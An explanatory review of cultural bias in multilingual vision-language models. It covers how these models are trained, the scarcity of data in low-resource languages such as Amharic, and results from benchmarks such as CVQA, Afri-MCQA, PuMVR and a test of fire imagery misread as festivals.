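# Cultural bias in multilingual vision-language models and how it affects the reading of images, especially in low-resource languages

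## How a multilingual vision-language model is built, and what counts as a cultural misreading

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes a reply. People use VLMs to read documents, search photographs and describe surroundings to users who cannot see them. Multilingual VLMs accept questions in many languages, in some cases more than a hundred, so someone in Addis Ababa can photograph a street scene and ask about it in Amharic. VLMs misread festivals, gestures, symbols and ordinary scenes more often when the picture comes from outside the West, and often do even worse when the question is in a language with little training data. Researchers call these failures cultural bias. They suspect two main causes, which are the mix of languages in the text the model learned to write from and the use of examples machine-translated from English to teach it to answer questions.

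Most experiments on the subject either keep the language of the question fixed and use pictures from different cultures, or keep the picture fixed and ask the question in different languages. A poor answer in Amharic about an Ethiopian photograph could stem from how the model processes the language or the picture. To tell which, it helps to know when Amharic text and pictures of Ethiopia each enter the model's training.

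### The parts of the model and the order of training

A typical VLM has a vision encoder, a base language model and a small connector between them. The vision encoder cuts the image into squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The connector converts these vectors into the form in which the language model handles words. The language model then takes the converted image and the question as one sequence and writes the reply token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, describe a recent model of this kind, in which the squares are 14 pixels wide and the connector merges every four of them into one vector. If v stands for the image vectors, x for the question and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a reply is

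P(y | v, x) = P(y₁ | v, x) · P(y₂ | v, x, y₁) · P(y₃ | v, x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training raises that probability for the replies in the training data. The image enters only as a condition, to the right of the bar. The language model generates every word of the reply, including the name of a festival or a judgment about a gesture. This is one reason researchers looking for the source of cultural bias examine that model's training text.

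Developers train the parts of a vision-language model separately and join them late. The base language model is first trained on text alone, learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly web pages. A model probably gets most of its Amharic, if any, at this stage, but the amount is small. In FineWeb2, a public collection of web text in languages other than English, Russian makes up 13.3 per cent of the documents and all African languages together make up less than 0.5 per cent, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026).

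The vision encoder learns from web images paired with the text that appeared beside them. It is usually trained as half of a dual encoder, with the other half handling text. Together they learn to place an image close to its own caption, and far from other captions, in a shared vector space. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained such an encoder on pairs in 109 languages, but took 90 per cent of the pairs from English web pages and only 10 per cent from pages in other languages. Even so, one version of the encoder came close to an earlier model with a more multilingual training set. When retrieving images from captions in 36 languages, it ranked the right image first 48.1 per cent of the time, against 50.0 per cent for the earlier model. However, a developer who builds a VLM from the encoder keeps only the image half, so anything the text half learned of a language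 such as Amharic is lost. The image half keeps only the visual distinctions it learned from the captions. If hardly any captions distinguished a clay coffee pot from a teapot, the encoder may give the two nearly the same vector, leaving the later stages of the VLM with little information to tell them apart.

Fusion training joins the two parts using images paired with text. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a case study of Basque, describes the common procedure, which trains only the connector and keeps the vision encoder and the language model frozen, so that the language model does not later receive vectors in an unfamiliar form. This training can include non-English captions. The Japanese model in *PLaMo 2.1-VL Technical Report* (2026) learned from Japanese and English captions in a ratio of 75 to 25, because in preliminary trials some English gave better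 results in Japanese than Japanese alone. Japanese captions are available at web scale, but a developer working in Amharic would struggle to find as many.

The next stage, instruction tuning, trains the language model and the connector (and in some recipes the vision encoder) on visual instruction data, which pairs images with questions or requests and model answers. For *Pangea*, Yue, Song and colleagues (2024) assembled six million such examples in 39 languages, with 40 per cent of the examples in English. They used machine translation for much of the rest, but acknowledge that translated data keeps the cultural concepts of its English source. Many developers then add a round of reinforcement learning. Native multimodal pretraining, a newer alternative to the whole sequence, introduces images while the language model is still learning from text. Shapourian and colleagues point out that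 it needs far more paired images and text, and such pairs are scarce in the languages that already have little text.

A claim that a VLM "supports" a language can therefore mean different things. In *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, Manea and Libovický (2025) reviewed 33 models and counted the languages in text training separately from those in training with images. Llama 3.2 has eight languages in text training and one in training with images, while Maya has 23 and eight. Centurio has 11 in text training and 100 in training with images. The makers of commercial models publish little about their language mix, so outsiders cannot make the same counts for those models.

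A low-resource language has little digital text or few captioned images for training, however many people speak it. Daniel Gerszon Mahler notes in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) that even languages with hundreds of millions of speakers can be scarce online. W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7 per cent of the websites it surveyed and Amharic on less than 0.1 per cent (*Usage of Amharic as content language*, 2026). Even so, *The African Languages Lab* (2025) gathered 2.94 billion tokens of Amharic, the most for any of 40 African languages, compared with 121 million for Luganda. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that trains existing language models further on African text, found just under a billion tokens of Amharic in three public collections. It capped English at a billion tokens and still had to repeat some of the Amharic to match it.

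### Four places where an answer can fail

In an invented example, a photograph shows a woman in an Ethiopian living room pouring coffee from a round clay pot with a long neck. Cut grass covers the floor, incense smokes on a small charcoal burner, and a guest sits with an empty cup. Someone asks in Amharic, "That was her first cup. Can she leave now?" By custom the host serves three rounds, the last of which carries a blessing, and a guest who leaves after the first may cause offence. A good reply would be that the guest should stay if she can, and otherwise explain to the host why she has to leave.

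The model can fail at *seeing what is there*, by mistaking the pot for a vase or missing the grass. It can fail at *understanding the question*, for instance by treating it as a question about whether the coffee is finished. It can get both right but miss the *local meaning*, the custom of the three rounds. Or it can fail at *judging what follows*, by explaining the three rounds correctly but then wrongly concluding that the guest is free to go.

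*MINERVA-Cultural* (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting such failures, though for video. The team collected 2,400 questions about 540 videos from 18 regions, with each question in the region's own language. People answered 95 per cent correctly, and the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 45 per cent correctly. For two models and six regions, the team then split the human solutions into pieces of evidence and looked for the first piece missing from the model's reasoning. They supplied that piece as a hint and ran the model again, so that an early mistake could not hide a later one. About 75 per cent of the errors were perceptual. These were 1.4 times as common for Egyptian Arabic and Tamil as for English, Japanese, Spanish and Russian, but language and culture varied together, so the difference cannot be attributed to either one alone.

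That 75 per cent can't be applied to photographs, because much of it comes from failures to find the right moment in a video that may last an hour. The scheme also has no category for misunderstood questions, so any such failures must have been placed in other categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the errors, including its own.

Text-only tests measure more cleanly how well a model understands the question. In the reading-comprehension results that Azime and colleagues compile, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averages 77.0 per cent in African languages and 87.2 per cent in those of western, northern and southern Europe. The smaller open model Gemma 3 averages 60.6 and 90.3 per cent. Newer models may well do better, but a VLM built on a language model like Gemma 3 is at a disadvantage in many African languages even before it processes an image.

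To separate local meaning from judgement, *MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took questions about Asian cultures that a model had got wrong and broke each into three to eight smaller ones, each testing a single fact. All the questions were in English, so a weak grasp of a local language could not affect the results. Claude Sonnet 4 got at least one of the smaller questions wrong in 62.1 per cent of cases, and an open Qwen model did so in 70.8 per cent. In these cases the model probably lacked a fact. In the rest, it answered every smaller question correctly. It could then usually answer the original question when given its own answers to the smaller ones, but Claude still failed in 2.6 per cent of all cases and Qwen in 10.7 per cent.

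Missing knowledge plays a large part in this result, while Singh and colleagues found only six or seven knowledge errors per hundred questions. The tasks differ, but part of the disagreement probably comes from where each team draws the line between perception and knowledge. Someone who has never seen an Ethiopian coffee pot before can describe its shape and colour without knowing its name. Singh and colleagues found that perception errors cluster around garments, rituals and signs, and they admit that they cannot cleanly separate perception from culture. A workable rule is to count anything an attentive stranger could report from the picture as perception, and anything only an insider could add as local meaning. One picture in MMA-ASIA shows a Chinese god with a dog in the upper corner. The model focused on the figure mentioned in the question and missed the dog, which a stranger would have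 noticed. Only an insider would know that the dog identifies the god as Erlang Shen.

### Three things called cultural bias

The phrase most often means lower accuracy for some cultures than for others. On the videos of MINERVA-Cultural, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.0 per cent for Telugu and 31.6 for Tamil, against 54.2 for British English. Researchers usually attribute such gaps to training data that favours rich and especially Western regions, as *JEEM* (2025), a study of four Arabic dialects, notes in its review of earlier work. But the same model scored higher on Korean videos (64.3 per cent, its best result) and Indonesian videos (56.0) than on British ones. Zheng and colleagues, who also find Korean culture among the best covered, point to the worldwide spread of Korean media. That fits an explanation based on the amount of data better than one based on geography.

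Falling back on a Western meaning is a narrower kind of misreading, defined by the direction of the errors. A model would do this if it mistook the Ethiopian coffee ceremony for a coffee break between friends and answered that the guest may leave. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (2025) reports a real and more dangerous case, in which a Qwen model labelled a wildfire as Guy Fawkes Night, the British bonfire festival. An accuracy score counts such errors the same as random mistakes, so detecting the pattern requires looking at which wrong answers the model gives.

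Another kind of misreading is stereotyped association. A model might give the right advice about the guest but add, because of the charcoal burner, that the family is poor. *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) summarises work by Ruggeri and Nozza, who found that models complete neutral descriptions of images with biased associations, particularly about women and minorities. These associations may not reduce accuracy at all. A remedy for one kind of bias can even worsen another. More photographs of coffee ceremonies in the training data might teach a model the three rounds but also strengthen its association of Ethiopia with ceremonies. Manea and Libovický warn of something similar when they object to showing a region only through its traditions.

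### The same answer in every language, or one fitted to the asker

If someone asks how many cups are on a tray, the number should be the same in Amharic, English and Japanese. Manea and Libovický call this language neutrality, meaning that the model represents the same concept in the same way in every language. They contrast it with cultural awareness, which means adapting answers to the asker's context. Their example is the phrase "family meal", which may bring to mind a Thanksgiving turkey in the United States and miso soup in Japan. The same applies when someone shows a model a photograph of a chicken, some eggs and a heap of onions and asks, "What can I cook from this for the holiday?" An Amharic speaker would probably want doro wat, the spiced chicken stew of Ethiopian feasts, so roast chicken with stuffing would be a poor answer, though not a false one.

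The question about the guest calls for neutrality, even though it seems to call for cultural awareness. The right advice depends on the custom in the photographed room, so a tourist who asks in English needs the same advice as a neighbour who asks in Amharic. Knowing a culture and adapting to the asker are separate abilities, so a test designer has to choose which to measure.

Neutrality is the easier of the two to measure. Zheng and colleagues kept the culture fixed, varied the language and counted how often a model chose the same option, right or wrong. The average across their models was 48 per cent. On items about Mongolia, Claude gave matching answers in Mongolian and English 65.2 per cent of the time, and no open model reached 50 per cent. Since each item has one correct option, every mismatch contains at least one error. Agreement and accuracy are different measures, as *Mitigating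 Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) makes clear. A model can score 60 per cent in each of two languages and fail on entirely different questions, and a model that gives the same wrong answer in every language is perfectly consistent.

For questions like the one about the holiday dish, the model has to find out the user's cultural background. Language is a weak clue, since an Amharic speaker may have grown up in Washington, although many tests use a language or a country as a proxy for a culture. The same 2026 work avoids the problem by stating the user's background in the prompt, and treats any change of answer caused by the language alone as a fault. That seems right when the user has stated a background, but most users don't, and then the language of the question is among the few clues available. Models use it inconsistently.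 In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), a text-only evaluation of Claude in six languages, one German reply included the number of a national crisis line, but the replies in other languages did not. A Romanian reply about commemorating the dead mentioned none of the Orthodox rites and read like a translation from English.

Developers also have better methods of training for neutrality across languages than for cultural awareness. They can reward a model for giving a caption and its translation the same vector. Manea and Libovický found no equivalent training objective for cultural awareness, only the hope that authentic pictures with local descriptions will produce it. Two thirds of the 23 benchmarks in their survey rely on translation, which favours the same meaning in every language, so a model can improve on most of them without becoming more culturally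 aware.

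## Questions written by native speakers: is the language or the knowledge missing?

A test made by translating English questions about Western photographs can't show whether a model has any knowledge of Ethiopia. Since 2024, several teams have instead asked people to write questions about pictures of the country they live in, each in both the local language and English, so that only the language changes. If a model can name an Ethiopian clay coffee pot when asked in English but not in Amharic, it has the knowledge but lacks the language. If it fails in both, it either lacks knowledge of the pot or can't detect it in the picture.

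### Two broad tests from 2024

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu et al., 2024) contains 10,374 questions in 31 languages from 30 countries. About 89 per cent of the contributors had lived in the country concerned for more than 16 years. The organisers urged them to use their own photographs, which were unlikely to be in any model's training data, but allowed openly licensed images for subjects such as celebrities and distant landmarks. Contributors wrote up to three questions per picture, each with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones, and produced the English versions by hand. A second person from the same community checked for mistakes and for questions that a reader could answer without the picture.

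GPT-4o, the best model tested, answered 75.4 per cent of questions correctly in English and 74.3 per cent in the local languages. Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly better in the local languages (68.5 per cent) than in English (66.9 per cent). The scores of open models, whose weights anyone can download, depended far more on the language. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the strongest of them, fell from 49.6 per cent in English to 35.5 per cent in the local languages. Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so the model lost more than half of its margin over guessing. On the Mongolian questions, it fell from 40 to 27.6 per cent. Part of the drop occurred because some open models did not officially support some of the languages.

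CVQA shows more about how the language of a question affects scores than about how the culture in a picture does. Some communities mostly wrote questions that ask for a name, while others wrote questions that need deeper knowledge, so the evidence about culture is much weaker. Mongolia's low score in English may only mean that its contributors wrote harder questions. Romero and colleagues advise caution in comparing countries.

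They also found that models score higher when the prompt lists the four options. When they removed the options from the prompt and took whichever of the four answers the model was most likely to write, LLaVA's score fell from 49.6 to about 30 per cent. Guessing would have given 25 per cent either way, because there were still four possible answers.

Open models have since caught up with the GPT-4o of 2024. *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) reports a CVQA score of 74.3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its prompts and averaging differ from the original ones, so the match is approximate.

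*All Languages Matter* (Vayani, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) presents ALM-bench, a test with 22,763 questions in 100 languages, linked to 73 countries. Native speakers corrected the questions but generally did not write them. For the cultural part, GPT-4o drafted questions in English from web pictures and their descriptions, then translated them. The native speakers rejected 10.7 per cent of the pictures and spent over 800 hours on the texts. In a sample from 51 languages, GPT-4o had made more mistakes of meaning and grammar than of culture.

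GPT-4o scored highest, at 78.8 per cent, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro at 74.3. The best open model, GLM-4V-9B, scored 51.8. GPT-4o's lead is somewhat suspect because the same model drafted the questions and served as a judge of the answers. But the gap between commercial and open models is too wide for this to explain, and Gemini comes from a different company.

The cultural part of ALM-bench can't separate language from knowledge, because each language has its own pictures and questions. A smaller part isolates language by translating 60 questions from an English test into all 100 languages and keeping the pictures the same. These questions cover ordinary scenes, food, memes and paintings.

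### Afri-MCQA: the same questions in English and in 15 African languages

CVQA has only five African languages, with about 200 questions each. Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Afri-MCQA*, followed its guidelines but collected around 500 questions in each of 15 languages from 12 countries, about 7,500 in all. They hired native speakers who lived in those countries and had passed a trial of 50 questions, and an experienced speaker of each language reviewed every entry. Each question exists in English and in the African language. Contributors also made audio recordings of the questions and answers in both languages, except for Sesotho and Zulu, which have no English audio.

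The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Pro and open Gemma models, and Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5-Omni models. Every prompt named the country. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to written questions, first with four answer options and then with none.

| Model | Four options, English | Four options, native | No options, English | No options, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
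| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7 | 76.3 | 37.8 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.8 | 43.6 | 19.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2 | 41.5 | 23.5 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 51.5 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.8 | 31.3 | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 50.7 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 2.7 |

(For Qwen 7B without options in English, the published average is 8.6, but the published scores for the 15 languages average 14.8, which the table uses.)

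Qwen 7B lost about three quarters of its above-chance score when tested in the native languages instead of English. Guessing would score 25, so the model's fall from 49.75 to 31.30 took it from 24.75 points above chance to 6.30, a loss of 18.45 points. By the same measure, Gemma 3n 4B lost 45 per cent and Gemini lost 4 per cent. Size made little difference within the Gemma family, as the 27-billion-parameter model also lost 45 per cent.

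Sesotho accounts for over 60 per cent of Gemini's small average loss. Gemini scored 87.6 per cent on the Sesotho questions in English and 65.4 per cent in the native language. Across the other 14 languages the gap is about one point, and in five of them, including Amharic, Gemini scored higher in the native language than in English. The Sesotho questions also look unusual because every open model in the table got its best English score on them. The smallest Gemma answered 74.6 per cent correctly, 23 points above its average. Something in the English versions, perhaps the wording of the options, may have made the right answer easy to spot.

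Without options even Gemini answers fewer than two questions in five. Guessing explains only a little of that. Suppose a model recognises the right answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its score with four options is then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

A score of 78.7 per cent gives *k* = 72 per cent, yet without options Gemini produced the right answer only 38 per cent of the time. So it often recognised an answer it couldn't supply, or used the options to rule out the wrong ones. The automated judge may also have marked some acceptable alternatives as wrong. Someone who photographs a dish and asks what it is gets no list of options, so 38 per cent is closer to the accuracy users would see.

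When questions come without answer options, changing the language sharply lowers the smaller models' scores. Gemma 3n 4B falls from 23.5 to 6.9 per cent. In this format the model has to write in the African language as well as read it, so it may fail some questions because it cannot produce words it understands.

A model can fail on a spoken question because it doesn't understand the speech, whatever it knows about the culture. When Tonja and colleagues asked the models to identify the language of each recording, the Qwen models were right 2 to 4 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking one of the 15 languages at random. In transcription, the word error rates of all models except Gemini ran from about 85 per cent to over 100 per cent, which is possible because added words count as errors. Unsurprisingly, these models answered only 2 to 5 per cent of spoken native-language questions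 correctly when they were given no answer options. Those scores are almost no evidence of what the models know about African life, but they matter in practice because many speakers of these languages read and write mainly in another one.

### Is language the main limit?

Tonja and colleagues conclude that weak language understanding is the models' main limitation, though they add that the models also lack knowledge. They base this on two text-only control tests. In AfriXNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AfriMMLU consists of general-knowledge questions with four answer options. When the language changed from English to an African one, the models' scores fell more on these tests than on the cultural questions.

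Comparing the points lost across the three tests is misleading, because a model that scores low in English has fewer points to lose. The next table shows both the points lost and the share of the above-chance score lost. Chance is 25 per cent on Afri-MCQA and AfriMMLU and 33.3 per cent on AfriXNLI.

| Model | Afri-MCQA | AfriMMLU | AfriXNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 points, 4% | 10.5 points, 15% | 13.4 points, 24% |
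| Gemma 3n 4B | 13.7 points, 45% | 24.6 points, 66% | 27.1 points, 60% |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 11.2 points, 42% | 17.9 points, 62% | 29.2 points, 62% |
| Qwen 7B | 18.5 points, 75% | 37.7 points, 77% | 46.8 points, 98% |
| Qwen 3B | 19.7 points, 77% | 31.1 points, 76% | 29.0 points, 90% |

Gemini and Gemma still lose more on the controls. For Qwen, the difference between AfriMMLU and the cultural questions disappears, since Qwen 7B lost twice as many points on AfriMMLU only because it had twice as many to lose there.

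A more serious problem is that the gap on Afri-MCQA measures the effect of changing the language of a cultural question, not missing cultural knowledge. Missing knowledge shows up in the English score, where language is no obstacle and Qwen 7B still gets half the questions wrong. The inference therefore compares one language effect with another and leaves out most of the evidence on knowledge.

Applying the formula above to the same data gives a better comparison. To answer a native-language question without guessing, a model has to recognise the right answer and still recognise it when the language changes. Qwen 7B recognises about 33 per cent of the answers in English and still recognises about 25 per cent of those in the native language, which leaves 8 per cent of the total. For Gemma 3n 4B the two shares are 40 and 55 per cent, which leaves 22 per cent. For Gemini they are 72 and 96 per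 cent.

A developer gains most by improving whichever is weaker, the model's language or its knowledge. If Qwen 7B lost nothing to the language, it would recognise 33 per cent of the answers in African languages instead of 8. If it knew every answer in English but still lost three quarters of them in African languages, it would reach only 25 per cent. Gemma 3n 4B would rise from 22 to 40 per cent with perfect language and to 55 with perfect knowledge. Language is therefore the tighter limit for the Qwen models, and knowledge for Gemma and Gemini. In this calculation, gaps in knowledge include everything that goes wrong in English, even misread pictures and faulty questions. The calculation also assumes that newly learned facts would be lost at the same rate as the old ones.

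Results for single languages support the same conclusion. On the Amharic questions, Gemma 3n 2B scored 41.2 per cent in English and 42.1 in Amharic, so asking in English didn't help. Qwen 7B also scored 41.2 in English but only 29.4 in Amharic. Tonja and colleagues also compared results across languages. If poor reading caused most of the failures, models should do worst on the cultural questions in the languages where they do worst on the controls. The correlations between the two scores were mostly weak and not statistically significant, though with at most 15 languages only a strong correlation would have been significant.

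The controls are limited too, because they contain no pictures. A model might read Amharic text well enough and still fail to connect an Amharic word with something in a photograph. A closer control would use picture questions with no cultural content, written in many languages. *MInfoVisQA* (2026) does this with matching questions about charts and tables in 24 languages, and in part of the test it changes only the language of the text inside the image.

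Evidence from Bengali also suggests that the knowledge is missing. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) tested questions about Bengali culture in Bengali dialects and historically related languages. Scores varied much more with the subject of the question than with the language or dialect. The team infers that missing knowledge is the main bottleneck, but acknowledges that its measure of how much knowledge a subject needs is rough. Low scores on politics, for instance, could come from failing to recognise a face or from answer options that are easy to confuse. Bengali has far more text online than Oromo or Chichewa, so the result is weak evidence about those languages, but it is consistent with the Gemma and Gemini figures.

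### Handing the model the missing knowledge

Another way to test whether a model lacks knowledge is to add that knowledge to the prompt. If the model then succeeds, it was missing the fact, but if it still fails, the problem is somewhere else.

In an early test of missing knowledge, *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used 1,060 yes-or-no questions, all in English to rule out language as a factor. Each asked whether a picture showed a particular thing familiar to speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish or Chinese. Many questions named a lookalike, for example another kind of drum when the picture showed a thavil, a South Indian drum. The team scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms. LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.2 on a test with common objects but 62.3 on these questions, while GPT-4o scored about 89 on both.

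For open models, the team then added the Wikipedia summary of the thing in question, a Wikipedia photograph of it, or both. Of the seven models that could take both, only two did better than with no help. The summary alone made every model answer "yes" more often. Longer prompts alone don't explain this, because most models benefited from the summary or lost very little when the question named something from an entirely different category, such as an animal for a picture of a drink. But they couldn't use a description to tell two similar objects apart.

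Given the same material, participants who mostly didn't know the objects scored 73 with the summary, 75 with the photograph and 81 with both. The material was therefore enough for an attentive person unfamiliar with the objects, and the models' problem was matching it to the picture. The models dated from 2024 and had at most 11 billion parameters, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model failing in English merely lacks a fact.

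Anugraha and colleagues used newer and larger open models and got more encouraging results, at least in English. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system adds relevant passages, in this case from Wikipedia, to the prompt. The questions came from CVQA and a collection about the world's cuisines. When the search used both the question and the picture and found highly relevant passages, models corrected 80 to 90 per cent of the mistakes they had made on CVQA without retrieval. That suggests most of those mistakes were due to missing information. The figure is probably an upper estimate, because the automated judge that rated relevance was given the right answer, and the top-rated passages may often have contained it.

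When given the least relevant passages, models kept only 40 to 60 per cent of the answers they had originally got right. The largest models were least affected by bad passages, but they were also the least likely to use good ones. A large model that has learned the wrong name for a dish may well keep using it even when given a correct article.

The team's most useful experiment on language kept the help the same and changed only its language. For each CVQA question, a large Qwen model wrote a caption of the picture after seeing the question and the correct answer. Four people checked 200 of the captions and gave them all the top mark for relevance. The team then had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate the captions into the language of each question's community, and people reviewed the translations. For the cuisine questions, the team did the same with food descriptions written by people.

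Captions in the local language helped much less than captions in English. In low-resource languages, Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored up to 32.4 points lower on CVQA with the translated captions, and Pangea scored up to 28.8 points lower despite its multilingual training. Translating only the instructions lowered scores far less, by about one or two points in well-resourced languages and somewhat more in the others. Scores fell less for Gemma models than for Qwen models. They also fell less for smaller models than for larger ones, apparently because the smaller models tended to revert to English in their replies.

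This is clearer evidence for a language limit than the gaps in Afri-MCQA, because the prompt contains the necessary information either way. If a model uses an English caption but not the same caption in a low-resource language, it has failed to read the caption. The largest drops are worst cases, and they are measured against the score with English help, so a model that lost 32 points may still have done better than it would with no help. Imperfect translations could explain part of the loss, but the review makes it unlikely that they explain most of it.

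The result is awkward for anyone building a tool for Amharic speakers. The best source on the three rounds of coffee may well be in Amharic, but models like these would probably make better use of an English article. Knowledge that exists only in the local language would then be the hardest for the model to use, even when the search finds it.

### One language in three scripts

Changing the language of a question changes its words, grammar and writing system together, but with Punjabi, researchers can change the writing system alone. About 50 million people in India use the Gurmukhi script, about 60 million in Pakistan use Shahmukhi, which is based on the Perso-Arabic alphabet, and many Punjabi speakers abroad or online use Roman letters. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026) presents 375 picture questions in all three scripts. The test, PuMVR, covers Punjabi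 festivals, objects and landmarks, along with simple analogies, shapes and text inside images.

The ten models averaged 76.3 per cent in Gurmukhi, 74.1 in Roman letters and 68.6 in Shahmukhi. The gap was widest for the open Llama 3.2 11B, which scored 62.1 in Gurmukhi and 45.9 in Shahmukhi. GPT-4o scored 90.9 in Gurmukhi and 86.7 in Shahmukhi. Shahmukhi came last even though it has more users than Gurmukhi.

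A question requires the same knowledge in every script, so missing cultural facts alone can't explain these gaps. Difficulty reading a script may not fully explain them either. The team wrote the questions in Gurmukhi and Roman letters first and then translated them into Shahmukhi, which could have made the Shahmukhi versions less natural. Models also had to copy out the full text of the chosen option, so a model that picked the right option but misspelled it got no credit.

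Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina also counted how often a model answered the same question correctly in all three scripts. GPT-4o did so for 78.1 per cent of the questions and Llama for 27.5 per cent. If success in one script were independent of success in another, the expected rate would be the product of the three accuracies, which is 68.5 per cent for GPT-4o (0.909 × 0.867 × 0.869) and 17.2 per cent for Llama. Both models did clearly better than that, so some of their ability carries over from one script to another.

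The open model Qwen2-VL 72B has the smallest spread of scores across the three scripts, about four points, and the differences aren't statistically significant. Judged by accuracy alone, it treats the scripts equally. But it answered only 54.7 per cent of the questions correctly in all three, close to the 53.3 per cent expected if its results in each script were independent. A question it answered correctly in Gurmukhi was hardly any more likely to be answered correctly in Shahmukhi.

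Adding the pictures did not close the gap between scripts. GPT-4o scored 74.1 per cent in Gurmukhi and 69.9 in Shahmukhi without them, and both scores rose by 16.8 points with them. The high scores without pictures also show a weakness of PuMVR as a test of vision. One question shows the sun and the moon and asks for the word that relates to "moon" as "day" relates to "sun", which a reader can answer from the text alone.

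## Tests with festivals, symbols and mixed scenes

A model can label a picture of a bonfire, a crowd and a night sky "Guy Fawkes Night" by association alone, and in Britain in early November the label would often be right. Several teams have tested whether models can interpret what a scene means or only match its most visible feature to the best-known label. These tests change the picture and mostly ask in English, whereas CVQA and Afri-MCQA keep the picture and change the language. The results of these image-based tests therefore concern the culture in the image and provide little evidence about low-resource languages.

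Naming the country a picture comes from is easier than naming the thing it shows, and naming the thing is easier than understanding it. *Tanawpamana* (2026), a test on Philippine heritage sites, distinguishes recognising a category, such as a castle, from recognising a particular example, such as Windsor Castle. It also asks for facts about each site. In *IndiaCultureVL-Bench* (2026), four small open models saw 100 computer-generated pictures of Indian dishes, dances, instruments and other things. On average they named the right country 84 to 99.9 per cent of the time, but they did badly at naming the tabla (a pair of drums), the veena (a kind of lute) or kathak (a classical dance). The image generator may have made the country easy to guess by drawing a stereotyped India. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) criticises cultural tests for generally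 checking only recognition, and not whether a model understands how culture shapes people's thoughts and dealings with one another.

### Fire as festival and as emergency

*Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* tested nine models on images of fire, a symbol with many meanings. The test used 77 photographs: 30 of Western festivals, 37 of non-Western traditions and 10 of emergencies such as wildfires and burning buildings. Each model received the same English prompt, which asked it to identify "the cultural event or tradition" and give its name and general category. The table shows the models' average accuracy, calculated from their published scores.

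| Subject | Place | Average, per cent | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Man | United States | 84 | 60–100 |
| Las Fallas | Spain | 64 | 0–100 |
| Guy Fawkes Night | Britain | 41 | 0–100 |
| Lewes Bonfire | England | 31 | 0–70 |
| Inti Raymi | Peru | 21 | 0–43 |
| Sadeh | Iran | 2 | 0–14 |
| Samhuinn | Scotland | 2 | 0–10 |
| Huobajie (Torch Festival) | China | 0 | 0–0 |
| Emergencies | various | 89 | 70–100 |

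The team interprets these scores as a Western bias, but they follow how famous a festival is more closely than where it comes from. Samhuinn is as Western as Burning Man, yet the models recognised it no more often than Sadeh and far less often than Inti Raymi. The scores are also unreliable. Every model's score for Guy Fawkes Night is a multiple of a third, which suggests that the test included only three photographs of it. GPT-4o has a score of zero for Huobajie, but a worked example shows it naming the festival correctly, so either the score or the example must be wrong.

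Most models recognised most emergencies. Five of them took at least one for a festival: Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered Las Fallas, and both sizes of Aya Vision, an open model from Cohere, answered Guy Fawkes Night. In the case already mentioned, of a wildfire read as Guy Fawkes Night, the larger Qwen model explained that the flames resembled the festival's bonfires and that the event appeared to be a public gathering. (Another table gives its answer as Burning Man.)

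The prompt invites this mistake because it presupposes that the picture shows a cultural event. The team deliberately chose this wording as a worst case and suggests the neutral "What is shown in this image?" for later work. The result shows that a leading question can make a model read a disaster as a celebration, but how often a model would do so with a neutral question is still unknown. People do ask leading questions, and someone who sends a picture of distant flames and asks which festival is on needs to be told that the picture doesn't show a festival.

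Two people also coded the models' replies by hand, noting whether each relied on generic features, such as fire and crowds, or on specific cultural details. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the team published examples instead of totals, so there is no explanation score to compare with the accuracy figures. In one example, GPT-4o justifies the label "Torch Festival" by citing clothes that resemble those of the Yi people, while Qwen mentions only a large bonfire at night surrounded by many people. Even the better explanation is weak evidence of how the model chose its label, since a model can produce a fitting reason for a label it reached in some other way.

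When the smaller Qwen model failed, it usually answered Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man, whereas GPT-4o's errors were more scattered. Qwen's errors are what we would expect if it were matching fire to a famous label. Pairs of images that differ in one detail, which researchers have used for gestures, would test this idea more directly. *VULCA-Bench* (2026) examines it on a larger scale for art, with 7,410 image-critique pairs from eight cultural traditions.

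### CultureVLM: almost 20,000 concepts

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) chose breadth over depth in *CultureVLM*. They used GPT-4o to extract 19,682 cultural concepts, such as dishes and historical figures, from Wikipedia articles about 188 countries and regions. They downloaded five pictures of each concept from Google Images and had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions in English. For a photograph of Peking opera, questions ask which kind of performance it shows, which instrument accompanies that kind of opera, and what the face paint and costume might symbolise. Annotators checked the test set, which has 31,382 questions about 11,085 of the better-known concepts.

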